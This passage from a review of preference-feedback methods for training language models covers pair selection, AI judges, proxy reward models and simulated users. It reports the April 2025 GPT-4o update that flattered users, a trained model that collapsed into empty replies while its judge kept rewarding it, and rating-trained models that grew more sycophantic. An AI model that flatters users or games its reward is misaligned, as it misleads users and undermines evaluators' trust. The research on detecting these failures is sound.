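For the language model, the rules that seek large gaps gained more than twice as much as random choice, while InfoMax and the dueling-bandit rules gained half as much or less. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better results than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The advantage also held on three other sets of prompts. Much of the advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies, but DRTS still gained more than twice as much as random choice on the other three benchmarks.

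Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a large gap in quality between two replies gives a clearer training signal. DPO makes the rejected reply less likely, which pushes the model away from good behaviour if both replies are excellent. The dueling-bandit rules, by contrast, are designed to show good replies during learning, so they tend to compare two strong ones.

Theoretical results also suggest that comparing promising replies can waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three replies, one good reply with a reward of 1 and two bad ones with a reward of 0. The system measures how promising a reply is by how much it might improve on the good reply. If the system has not yet tried the good reply, then as far as it knows both bad replies could be much better. It therefore compares the bad replies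 with each other, which gives no information about how either one compares with the good reply.

They prove that the system has at least a 16% chance of continuing to perform badly for at least exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. To fix this, they compare a reply from the current model with one from the previous version. Their proof that this avoids such long delays covers only a fixed list of replies to a single prompt.

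### How far the quality-gap result extends

The advantage for reward models is less certain. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process for their two new rules with five random seeds. The language model's average gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, a little below the main results but still well above random choice. The reward model's average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random choice in the main table. The main results may somewhat overstate the rules' performance because the researchers chose each rule's settings by its scores on these benchmarks.

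The benefit of choosing comparisons also depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS gained 0.181, a difference about as large as the usual variation between seeds. With IPO, another alternative, the gains were 0.123 and 0.158. Under both methods, chosen pairs reached their best results with fewer labels, but random pairs largely caught up. Keeping random pairs and switching from DPO to SimPO raised the average score more than keeping DPO and switching to DRTS, but this was because of AlpacaEval 2. DRTS with DPO scored higher on the other three benchmarks.

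Large gaps are also easier to find when some of the replies are bad. In another test, Melikidze and colleagues used DRTS with different groups of models.

| Models that wrote the replies | Gain for language model |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| The 15 largest | +0.017 |
| The 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| The 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

With only the largest models, most of the gain disappeared. The table has no results for random choice from each group, so it does not show whether DRTS was still better than random there. But it shows that a designer can get much of the benefit of 30 models with ten varied ones.

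It is also unclear whether the quality-gap rules need labels. DeltaQwen always pairs a reply from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a version with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. It used no labels and gave the highest gain with DPO, though it did poorly at training reward models. A system that looks for two replies far apart in quality can usually predict which one the judge will prefer. The judge's answer then provides little information, but the pair may still be a valuable training example. A useful test would be to train on DRTS pairs using the selector's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues did with easy pairs, and see how much the judge's labels add.

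The selector also relied on preference data not included in the count of 5,000 to 10,000 labels. Its estimates came from 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model, which its developers had already trained on that data. Melikidze and colleagues hope to use their method in expert fields and less common languages, where a good reward model may not yet exist.

### When random choice did as well

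*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested chosen pairs in *online DPO*, where the language model keeps writing new replies and training directly on the labels. It used Muldrew and colleagues' original rule, which first picks prompts with high entropy, then pairs of replies with large differences in implicit reward. The random baseline was also online, so the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing.

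They trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. The judges ranged from a small reward model, DeBERTa, to OpenAI's GPT-5. For each combination of task, model and judge, they trained three times with each method and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations, including all six with judges from the GPT-5 family:

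| Task | Model trained | Judge | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama, 3 billion | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen, 1.7 billion | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma, 2 billion | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen, 7 billion | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen, 7 billion | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen, 7 billion | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

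Choosing pairs also increased the time for one round of collecting labels and updating the model from 9 seconds to 181, about 20 times as long. The delay matters less if people need hours to label the batch, but it would be hard to justify without better results.

Oh and colleagues also used standard multiple-choice tests to check whether the models kept their general abilities. Some models got worse at these tests while their win rates rose. In one case, they trained the Gemma model with a safety judge. Its replies averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty. Its win rate was above 70%, presumably because an empty reply cannot be harmful. With the DeBERTa judge, the Llama model gave unrelated replies, such as a comment about an election when someone asked what naphthalene does.

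Choosing pairs seemed to make these collapses less common. On the harmlessness task, the Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with the safety judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa when pairs were random, but almost nothing when they were chosen. Across the whole study, the average loss exceeded 5 points in seven combinations with random pairs and three with chosen pairs. However, in most of these cases the spread of the results is consistent with one run losing nearly 30 points and two losing little, so the difference may be due to a handful of runs. Chosen pairs did not prevent collapses on the instruction task, where three models lost more than 9 points on average with at least one judge.

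Even without a collapse, choosing pairs could improve one measure and worsen the other. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on the harmlessness task, chosen pairs led to slightly better accuracy than random pairs for all three models, but lower win rates. A designer could reasonably prefer either the higher accuracy or the higher win rates.

Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Stronger models might benefit even less from choosing pairs because they have already learned most of what they need, but these experiments don't show that. The result is good evidence against using this rule in online DPO, but weaker evidence against choosing pairs in general.

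### What might explain the disagreement

The three studies differ in almost every part of the experiment.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of replies | The model in training | 30 other models | The model in training |
| Best or only rule tested | Most uncertain outcome | Large gap in estimated reward | High entropy, then large gap in implicit reward |
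| What the labels train | A reward model, which then trains the language model | The language model directly, or a separate reward model | The language model directly |
| Main baseline | Offline training | Random pairs | Random pairs in online training |
| Main measure | Win rate from the labelling simulator | Benchmarks | Win rate from the labelling judge, and benchmarks |

The different baselines explain part of the disagreement. The tenfold saving is a comparison with offline training, while Oh and colleagues trained their random baseline online. Both sets of results could be correct if most of the tenfold saving comes from training online. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing pairs improved on the online baseline in the Google DeepMind study.

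Another likely reason is that a pair worth asking about is not always a good pair for training the language model. Asghari and colleagues' rule is close to InfoMax, which was among the worst rules for training a language model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. In that study, DPO trained directly on the pairs that InfoMax selected. Asghari and colleagues instead used the labels on uncertain pairs to train a reward model, which then rated 16 replies to each prompt. Their language model learned largely from pairs in which one reply was rated very high and the other very low.

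Some of the other results fit this explanation. InfoMax did slightly better than random choice at training reward models on three of the four sets of prompts in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but clearly worse on the fourth. Zhao and Jun also found a benefit from asking about uncertain pairs when the labels trained a reward model. When Asghari and colleagues updated their language model without a reward model, the results were only somewhat better than those of offline training. None of the three studies tested the explanation directly, which would mean training a reward model on labels for uncertain pairs and then running DPO on pairs whose answers that model scores far apart.

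The failure of Oh and colleagues' rule is harder to explain, since it also selects pairs with large differences in reward. One possibility is that replies from a single model are too similar. DRTS lost most of its gain when only large models wrote the replies, and a single model's replies may vary even less. Another is that the implicit reward is a poor guide to quality. Before training, it is zero for every reply, so the rule cannot rank one pair above another, whereas Melikidze and colleagues' selector could use a trained reward model from the first question. Repeating the online DPO experiment with that selector would show which explanation is better, because the replies would still come from one model.

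The measures of success could also matter. In the Google DeepMind study, Asghari and colleagues report only win rates from the simulator that supplied the labels, and Oh and colleagues' experiments show that such win rates can rise while a model loses its abilities. The Google DeepMind models are unlikely to have collapsed completely, because the simulator was far larger than the judges behind the worst failures and the sample replies were coherent. Smaller losses would not show up in a win rate, but standard benchmarks on the four trained models would reveal them without new labels.

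## Can cheaper judges replace some human answers?

Choosing questions well reduces the number of answers a designer has to buy. The designer can also pay less per answer by getting some of them from a language model, from a small model trained to imitate an expert, or from clicks users make anyway. Whether this works depends on how often the cheaper judge is wrong and whether its mistakes tend to go in the same direction.

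### AI judges

An *AI judge* is a language model that compares replies in place of a person. It receives a prompt, two replies and a description of what makes a good reply, and it picks the better one. The person may then only need to write the description. In one method from Kwon's thesis, users state their goal in words or with a few examples, and a language model expands this into detailed feedback for the agent.

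OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). If the instructions, prompt and replies take up 1,500 tokens and the verdict takes 100, one judgement costs 2 cents, compared with 10 to 70 cents for a trained annotator's comparison. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the judgement costs 12 cents, slightly more than the cheapest human comparisons. The saving is much larger when the model replaces a programmer or a lawyer.

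AI judges can also label a system's newest replies within seconds, which helps because labels on old replies go out of date. They apply the same instructions to the ten-thousandth pair as to the first, without fatigue. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. The mix of human and AI labels used to train the leading models is not public.

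An AI model's labels can be about as useful as people's. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on two public datasets. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the model trained with labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat its starting version 59.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% when trained with the original human labels. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, the figures were 49.2% and 51.0%, so neither set of labels helped much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another AI model, judged these comparisons, and it may favor some of the same answers as GPT-4o.

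For some tasks, an ordinary program can judge the replies. Lambert gives two examples, a maths problem where the preferred reply is one with the correct answer, and a poem in which every sentence must start with "g". Such labels cost almost nothing, but they can cover only what a program can check.

### Noise and bias

An annotator who occasionally misreads a reply adds *noise*. These mistakes go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out over many labels. Always favouring the longer reply is a *bias*, and more labels from the same annotator only repeat it. People have biases too, and Lambert lists preferences for long replies, certain formatting and replies that agree with the reader.

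Suppose a company wants to know how often people prefer its new chatbot to its old one. The true figure is 55%, but an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of replies and reports 60%. The 95% margin of error is about 1 point, so the company would put the figure between 59% and 61%. The margin measures only random error, so it would shrink to 0.1 points with a million labels, but the judge's bias would still make the estimate 5 points too high.

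The company could instead ask people about 100 pairs. Their answers have no such bias, but the margin of error is about 10 points, too wide to tell whether the new chatbot is better.

It can do better by combining the two. People label a random 100 of the 10,000 pairs, and the company calculates

corrected win rate = AI win rate on all 10,000 pairs + average of (human label − AI label) on the 100 pairs,

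where a label is 1 if the new chatbot wins and 0 if it loses. Suppose the AI judge and the people disagree on 10% of pairs. In 7.5% the AI judge alone picks the new chatbot, and in 2.5% the people alone do. The second term is then −5 points on average, which removes the bias.

The corrected figure is also more precise than the human labels alone, because the two judges usually agree and their difference varies less than the labels do. Its variance is

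0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000 + (0.10 − 0.05²) / 100 ≈ 0.0010.

An estimate from n human labels alone has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 / n, which falls to 0.0010 at about n = 250. Combined with the judge's labels, the 100 human labels therefore give about the same precision as 250 human labels alone, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. It doesn't require the AI judge to be accurate, but it makes three other assumptions:

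- The pairs that people label are a random sample of the pairs the AI judge labels. If people label only the hard ones, the correction will be wrong for the rest.
- Nobody has trained or adjusted the AI judge on those 100 answers, since it would then agree with them more often than with new ones.
- The human answers are what the company wants to know. If people also favour long replies, the corrected figure will too.

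The margin of error is itself rough here, because 100 labels contain only about ten disagreements.

The gain depends heavily on how often the two judges disagree. In the table, the bias stays at 5 points and only the rate of disagreement changes.

| Pairs on which AI and people disagree | Human labels that 100 corrected ones replace |
|---|---|
| 5% | 500 |
| 10% | 250 |
| 20% | 125 |
| 30% | 80 |

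When the AI judge disagrees with people about 25% of the time, the correction doesn't improve the estimate, and at higher rates it makes the estimate worse than ignoring the judge. GPT-4o was near the 25% point on HH-RLHF, where its labels led to an accuracy of 74.7% in Xu and colleagues' tests. A refinement gives the AI labels less weight when they agree poorly with people. At 30% disagreement, a weight of 0.4 makes 100 human labels as useful as about 118 would be on their own, instead of 80.

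The correction also saves money only if the AI labels cost less than the human labels they replace. At 2 cents each, 10,000 AI labels cost $200, while the 150 human labels they replace would cost $15 to $105 from trained annotators. For ordinary chatbot replies, the company should hire people for longer or use fewer AI labels. If only a lawyer can judge the replies, at $67 a pair, the AI labels save about $10,000.

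Measuring a win rate is easier than training on AI labels, because the correction fixes the average but not the individual labels. If the 5 points come from long replies, a chatbot trained on the AI labels will learn to write longer ones. The bias then grows, and the 100 human answers no longer measure it because they are about the old replies. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a weak judge kept rewarding a model that had collapsed into empty replies. A designer who trains against an AI judge therefore needs new human answers as the model changes.

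### A small model that imitates an expert

When the expert is too expensive to label everything, a system can buy a few expert labels, train a small model on them and let that model label the rest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, tested this with Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

1. The model learned from about 3,000 example conversations, then wrote four replies to each of 16,800 new prompts.
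2. An expert scored about 1,700 of the replies from 0 to 5 and gave reasons.
3. A second copy of Llama-2 learned to imitate these evaluations, and then scored the remaining replies.
4. For each prompt, the replies with the highest and lowest scores became a pair for DPO.

The imitator labelled about 15,000 pairs, about nine times as many as the expert's scores could have covered. Training on them raised the model's results on AlpacaEval 2 and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 1 point each. Using the expert's scores without an imitator gained less than 0.1 points.

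More expert scores did not always help. The table shows the gains in percentage points when Chen and colleagues randomly picked which replies to score. Results typically varied by about half a point between runs.

| Expert scores bought | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | −0.83 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.62 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.00 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +1.20 |

The AlpacaEval 2 gains shrank while the imitator was still getting more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a less accurate imitator keeps the model from learning the imitator's quirks too well, but results varied so much between runs that the decline could also be chance. They also tried picking replies that differed as much as possible from one another, which usually added a few tenths of a point on MMLU and made no clear difference on AlpacaEval 2.

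These experiments used a GPT model as the "expert", so they show that a small model can stand in for a larger one, which is easier than standing in for a person. The 15,000 labels contain no more information about the expert's preferences than the 1,700 scores did. The imitator can smooth out noise in those scores because it learns patterns that hold across many of them, but it will also learn the expert's biases and repeat them in thousands of new labels.

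### Sending only the hard cases to people

A system can let an AI judge answer the easy questions and send the rest to a person. It is difficult to tell which questions are hard, because an AI judge can be confidently wrong. *RLTHF* looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others. GPT-4o first labels every pair of replies, and a reward model learns from those labels. *RLTHF* then checks how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice than the other reply.

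If the choice is well ahead, the label fits the pattern and the system keeps it. If the two replies are about level, or the choice is slightly behind, the system asks a person. If the choice is far behind, the label contradicts strong evidence from the other pairs, and the system automatically reverses it. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that fit best, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. The system repeats each human label several times so that the AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. The process then repeats.

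With human labels for 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, or about 9,700, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The accuracy gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. The next table shows how often models trained on each set of labels beat their starting version.

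| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on hard pairs (*RLTHF*) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels on all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Corrected human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "corrected" labels make these results look better than they would with real annotators. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth. *RLTHF* then used these corrected labels wherever it called for a human answer. Because they all match a reward model's predictions, they are easy for a reward model to learn. Producing them also took the full set of human labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

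Real people would probably do worse on the questions they received. Xu and colleagues made the correction because the human mistakes in the original data were mixed up with the hard cases their method selects. They expect people to make fewer mistakes when labeling less, which is plausible but untested here. Extra care won't help much when the two replies are almost equally good.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing hard pairs for people to label. In a test with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. When Xu and colleagues still sent the hard pairs to people but didn't repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, so choosing the pairs did little by itself. The random baseline, as they describe it, only mixed human labels with AI ones. A fairer baseline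 would repeat and filter the labels in the same way, but choose at random which pairs people label.

### Feedback that users give anyway

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Some products show two replies and record which one the user picks. Lambert notes that Midjourney, an image generator, trains on such choices. This feedback costs the company almost nothing and comes from the people it wants to please. But users choose when to click, so the answers are not a random sample, and a user may rate a reply before finding out whether its advice was good.

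In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. A shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

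OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those required for release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but that trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it shared much of the new reward's bias. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

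ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so noise was hardly a concern. With that many users, even a slight preference for flattery becomes a reliable signal, and training will follow it. A few experts who talked to the model for longer judged it more accurately. A company could correct for the users' bias by having people other than the flattered users judge a random sample of the same conversations, as in the win-rate example. Lambert mentions a similar open question about paid labelling: whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies.

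This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, not an experiment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. It did not publish a test of the update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

### Judgements that experts find hard

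AI judges would save the most money on questions that only experts can answer, but they have done worst on these questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

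People found this hard too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. After them, agreement rose to 68% on pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident. The final test kept 92 pairs on which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least 2 points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on these 77% of the time. The scoring took about 90 hours, or roughly an hour per pair in the final test, with four researchers each spending about 10 minutes on a proposal.

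Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the worst agreed on about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only Fable 5's was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, so giving it more time to reason helped. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Baig and colleagues cancelled this bias by averaging over both orders, which doubles the cost of each judgement.

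Another bias was harder to remove. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question most directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, where the proposals answered the same question and guessing would have got half. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

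Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would lead to better research. The 77% also applies only to pairs that a researcher felt sure about, and people would agree less on ordinary ones. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that 10 minutes per proposal is too short for people to form a considered opinion, and that the models wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might raise the scores of both people and models.

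At the current level of agreement, correcting AI labels with human ones would barely reduce the number of human answers needed. Suppose an AI judge agrees with researchers 60% of the time, and the judge and the researchers each pick either side of a pair equally often. Even with the best weighting and unlimited AI labels, 100 answers from researchers would be only as informative as about 104 without the AI labels.

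## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

An experiment with simulated users can correctly identify the better of two methods but misjudge the size of its advantage. Suppose a robot needs 200 random questions or 100 chosen ones to learn what a simulated user wants, but 240 random or 200 chosen ones with a real person. Choosing the questions halves the number needed with the simulated user but reduces it by only a sixth with the real person.

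A simulation can also be right about users on average but wrong about individuals. Suppose half of all users want the cleaning robot to go around the rug. A simulator that tosses a coin for each user will match this split, but half of its answers will differ from what that user would say. A researcher who only wants to pick the better of two query methods needs the simulation to rank them correctly. A company deciding whether a method is worth its computing costs also needs an accurate estimate of how much the method saves. A system that learns what one person wants needs the simulation to match that person's answers.

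### The same experiment with people and with GPT-4o

Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment with 530 people from 52 countries, then repeated it with GPT-4o simulating each person. They compared chatbots rather than ways of choosing questions, but the results are relevant to all three requirements.

The participants had all taken part in an earlier study, PRISM, in 2023. In that study, 1,500 people rated chatbot replies and described how they wanted AI to behave. Kirk and colleagues compared four models, all from the Llama family:

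- The *original* model had no extra training.
- The *pooled* model learned from everyone's PRISM ratings together, using DPO.
- The *personal* model learned from the same ratings, but also learned a short code for each person that adjusts its replies to them.
- The *prompted* model received a written description of the person.

Each person had four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four replies, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the models. They did not know which model was which.

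| Model | Chosen on its first reply | Final rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

GPT-4o played each participant using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how AI should behave. In one version, it read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held the conversations itself before ranking the models. Kirk and colleagues measured its accuracy with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

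| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 79% |

The last row compares two judgements that a person made in the same round. It may overstate how consistent people are, since they might agree with themselves less after a week, but GPT-4o fell far below it. At 61% agreement, adding GPT-4o's labels to 100 human comparisons would help only about as much as collecting five more human comparisons.

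The averages matched much better, with the overall strengths of the four models correlating at 0.98 or more between people and simulations. That is a fairly easy test, because there were only four models and most of the gaps between them were large. The personal and pooled models were close and harder to order, and GPT-4o ranked them the wrong way round when it read people's conversations. Researchers who compare two good query methods will often face a gap this small.

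Position bias helps explain how the averages can be right when so many single answers are wrong. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. People ranked the first model best 24.1% of the time and the last one 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so the bias helped every model equally and cancelled out in the averages. It would not cancel out in a test where the system always lists its current top-rated option first.

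The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the real ones did. They kept to standard debates such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. If users are alike, a system can apply what it learns from one user to others, so simulations probably understate how many people the system must ask. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since built more advanced simulators.

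### How much to ask each user

The personal and pooled models learned from the same ratings, about 46 per person, but only the personal model used information about who gave each one. This raised its average rating by 1.5 points out of 100, and its lead in the final rankings was small enough to be chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking a varied group of people, and a new user can get that benefit without rating anything.

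At the 8p per judgement that Kirk and colleagues paid, 46 ratings from a new user would cost about £3.70. In hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription, people offered 10 cents more for the personal model than for the pooled one, a difference that was not quite significant. At that rate, it would take nearly a year to recover the cost of the ratings. For an ordinary chatbot, it seems better to spread a label budget over many people and ask each for only a few ratings. This is an inference from one training method, and the study did not vary the number of ratings per person. Forty-six may be too few to learn someone's tastes.

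User objections are unlikely to be the main obstacle to asking people more questions. On average, participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their judgements at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history.

But more ratings of the same kind can make a model worse. The pooled and personal models scored 0.5 points higher than the other two on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. People rated responses 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, when length and other traits were equal. Asking each user for more ratings would teach a model this preference more precisely. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, so a simulated test would not have revealed the problem. Asking people later whether the advice had helped them might reveal it.

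### Simulated customers are easier to serve

The next two studies used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, with a success rate as high as 77.8%.

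One reason is that simulated customers volunteer more information. A real customer may say only that they need help with a return, while a simulator supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. This leaves the agent with less to ask about, so tests of when an agent should ask will probably understate how many questions real customers would have to answer. The results Zhang and colleagues reported for limits on questions also came from simulated customers.

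Simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how humanlike it was and higher on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task. Subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings therefore wouldn't correct them. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. When Zhou and colleagues prompted one model to act more like the people in their study, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

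Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. This 8.9-point difference is larger than many differences between methods. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, and grouped the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. Their calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users across these groups.

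The error was 15.1 points even for participants in the United States. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. The error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a method that needs less human feedback in simulation may also need less with some groups but not with others.

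Part of the calibration error probably comes from having only five simulated runs per task. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five, which would make the task look harder in simulation than it is, even if the simulated customer were perfect. The small number of runs can't easily explain the difference between the two dialect groups, because Seshadri and colleagues compared both with the same simulated runs.

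### Gains that shrink or disappear with people

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) came close to testing directly whether learning from feedback saves users effort. The system summarised articles and was designed to learn the user's style from their edits, so that later summaries would need less editing. With GPT-4o as the user, two methods of learning from edits beat a system that learned nothing, even after a single edit.

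With real people, one method showed no improvement. The other did, but the people in its group seemed to be only deleting sentences, and the researchers concluded that neither method had helped. The final groups had only 8 to 13 people, so this is weak evidence about the methods. There is stronger evidence that the simulated user, GPT-4o, edited differently from people. For a children's audience, its edited summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. Gröner and Chiou judged GPT-4o's style to be more extreme and more consistent than people's, which makes it easier to learn.

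Training on simulated users can produce the same problem. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages from real chatbot users. AI judges scored the conversations to supply the reward.

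Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model as the simulator helped when it was trained on real messages, but not when it was role-playing.

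Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. With the realistic simulator, the role-play-trained assistant scored 72.9 and its rival 82.5. Testing with a second simulator is therefore an easy way to find out which gains depend on the simulator used in training. But it didn't predict the result with people, who saw no difference between the role-play-trained assistant and the untrained one, even though the untrained one scored only 60.9 with the realistic simulator.

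Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied how users react when an assistant disagrees with them. Huang took real conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and asked simulators to write the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant said. The Claude row comes from about 200 conversations, and the others from about 1,800 each.

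| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people who replied | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a false belief, Luna often corrected it, even though Luna was playing a user who held that belief. The other two simulators in the table came closer to the human difference in how often users object to challenges and to endorsements, but they objected too often overall. A system that learns from users' objections would get more feedback from these simulators than from people, and much of Luna's feedback would be about facts rather than what the user wants. Huang used language models to label the conversations, and no human checked the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

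### What simulators usually leave out

Most simulated users answer instantly, never tire and never leave. Researchers have measured how real people differ from them in these ways, but rarely how those differences affect the amount of feedback a method saves, so the worked examples in this part are inferences.

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a system which words are positive and which are negative. They timed people as they picked or ranked words, and used those times to estimate how long a single label would take. They used simulated answers, based on real word ratings, to count how many questions of each kind the system needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per question by the number of questions gives the total time.

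| Question | Seconds each | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
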